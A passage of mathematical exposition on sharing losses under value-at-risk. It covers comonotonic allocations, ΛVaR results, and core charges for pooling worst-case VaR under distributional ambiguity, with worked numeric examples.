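In the optimal division of the four-scenario loss, firm 2 loses 15 when the total loss is 20 but only 5 when it is 100. Firm 2 would therefore benefit if a loss of 20 grew to 100, which gives it a poor incentive to prevent the larger loss. An allocation is comonotonic if every share is an increasing function of the total loss. Requiring comonotonic allocations ensures that no firm benefits from a larger total loss, and it also rules out the divisions that exploit VaR.

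For constant levels, the effect follows from ordinality. Let fᵢ(X) be party i's share, where the increasing functions fᵢ add up to the identity, and let rᵢ be party i's worst-case VaR of the whole loss. The functions must be continuous, because an upward jump in one would require a downward jump in another. By ordinality, party i's VaR is fᵢ(rᵢ). If r is the smallest of the rᵢ, then

f₁(r₁) + … + fₙ(rₙ) ≥ f₁(r) + … + fₙ(r) = r.

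The party whose VaR is r can achieve this total by taking the entire loss. In the example, two firms at level 0.05 cannot bring the total below 20. If firm 1 used the level 0.03, its VaR of the whole loss would be 100. Splitting the loss equally would then give a total of 60, while the best comonotonic allocation would assign the whole loss to firm 2, for a total of 20.

Liu and Schied prove the corresponding result for ΛVaR, again with one party taking the whole loss. They require increasing functions Λᵢ, continuous capacities, shares that all have the same sign, and a non-negative ΛVaR of the whole loss for every party. A share of a positive loss is no larger than the loss, so when Λᵢ is increasing, the tolerated probability is no higher for the share than for the whole.

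The result depends on both the direction of Λ and the sign of ΛVaR. With the decreasing function in the last example, two equal halves are comonotonic and have a total of 20, compared with 100 for one firm alone. If we instead subtract 100 from every outcome of X and Λ rises from 0.02 to 0.05 at −50, one firm alone has a worst-case ΛVaR of −50, but two equal halves have −40 each, a total of −80. The sign condition is unnecessary if every Λᵢ is constant for negative losses. For parties with identical functions and one atomless capacity, the result holds for all losses only if those functions are constant for negative losses.

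Comonotonic allocations avoid hidden concentrations, but they give the whole loss to the party with the most lenient evaluation. If firm 1 trusts P1 and firm 2 trusts P2, firm 2 takes the whole loss because its VaR is 10, while firm 1's is 20. Parties who minimise their total VaR also would not choose such an allocation. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) shows that, under some conditions on the total loss, comonotonic allocations are never Pareto-optimal for three or more parties who use VaR under one model.

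### Dividing the capital instead of the loss

The parties can also pool their losses, compute one worst-case VaR for the pool, and divide it among themselves. This avoids splitting the random loss into pieces that each party can ignore. The parties have to agree on what each will be charged, and a coalition of some of them may leave if it would pay less on its own. The core is the set of ways to divide the pool's worst-case VaR that give no coalition a reason to leave.

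Chen and Xie (2021), in *Sharing the value-at-risk under distributional ambiguity*, study this game for parties who agree on an ambiguity set for the joint distribution of their losses. For sets based on convex moment conditions or on Wasserstein distance to reference distributions, they show that the worst-case VaR of a merged coalition is at most the sum of the separate worst-case VaRs, and they give core charges that are easy to compute.

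When only the means and covariances of the losses are known, the worst-case VaR at level 0.05 is the mean plus 4.36 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so pooling losses never increases the total worst-case VaR. Suppose two firms have uncorrelated losses with mean 0 and standard deviations of 3 and 4. Their worst-case VaRs are 13.1 and 17.4 separately, and 21.8 for the combined loss. Charging each firm in proportion to the covariance of its loss with the total gives 7.8 and 13.9. With any number of firms, these charges are in the core, because the covariance of a coalition's loss with the total is at most the product of their standard deviations.

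The result depends on the ambiguity set. With only P1 and P2 in the set, a firm that loses 50 in the third scenario and a firm that loses 50 in the fourth each have a worst-case VaR of 0 at level 0.05, but their pool has a worst-case VaR of 50. The core is then empty, because neither firm would pay anything to join.

In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) let coalitions redistribute the random losses at the lowest total cost and then settle with cash. If every party's risk measure is convex, every coalition has a non-empty core. VaR is not convex, and under it a coalition's core can be empty even without ambiguity.

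Suppose three firms at level 0.05 share one atomless model, with three disjoint events of probability 0.10. In each event two firms lose 1 and the third gains 1, with a different pair losing each time, and no firm gains or loses anything outside these events. Any two firms have a combined loss of 2 in one event and 0 otherwise. They can split that event into halves of probability 0.05 and each take the loss on one half, so their smallest total VaR is 0. All three together lose 1 with probability 0.30 and can disregard losses only on events of total probability 0.15, so their smallest total VaR is 1. The three charges must therefore add up to 1, but no pair will pay more than 0 in total, so the charges cannot add up to more than 0.
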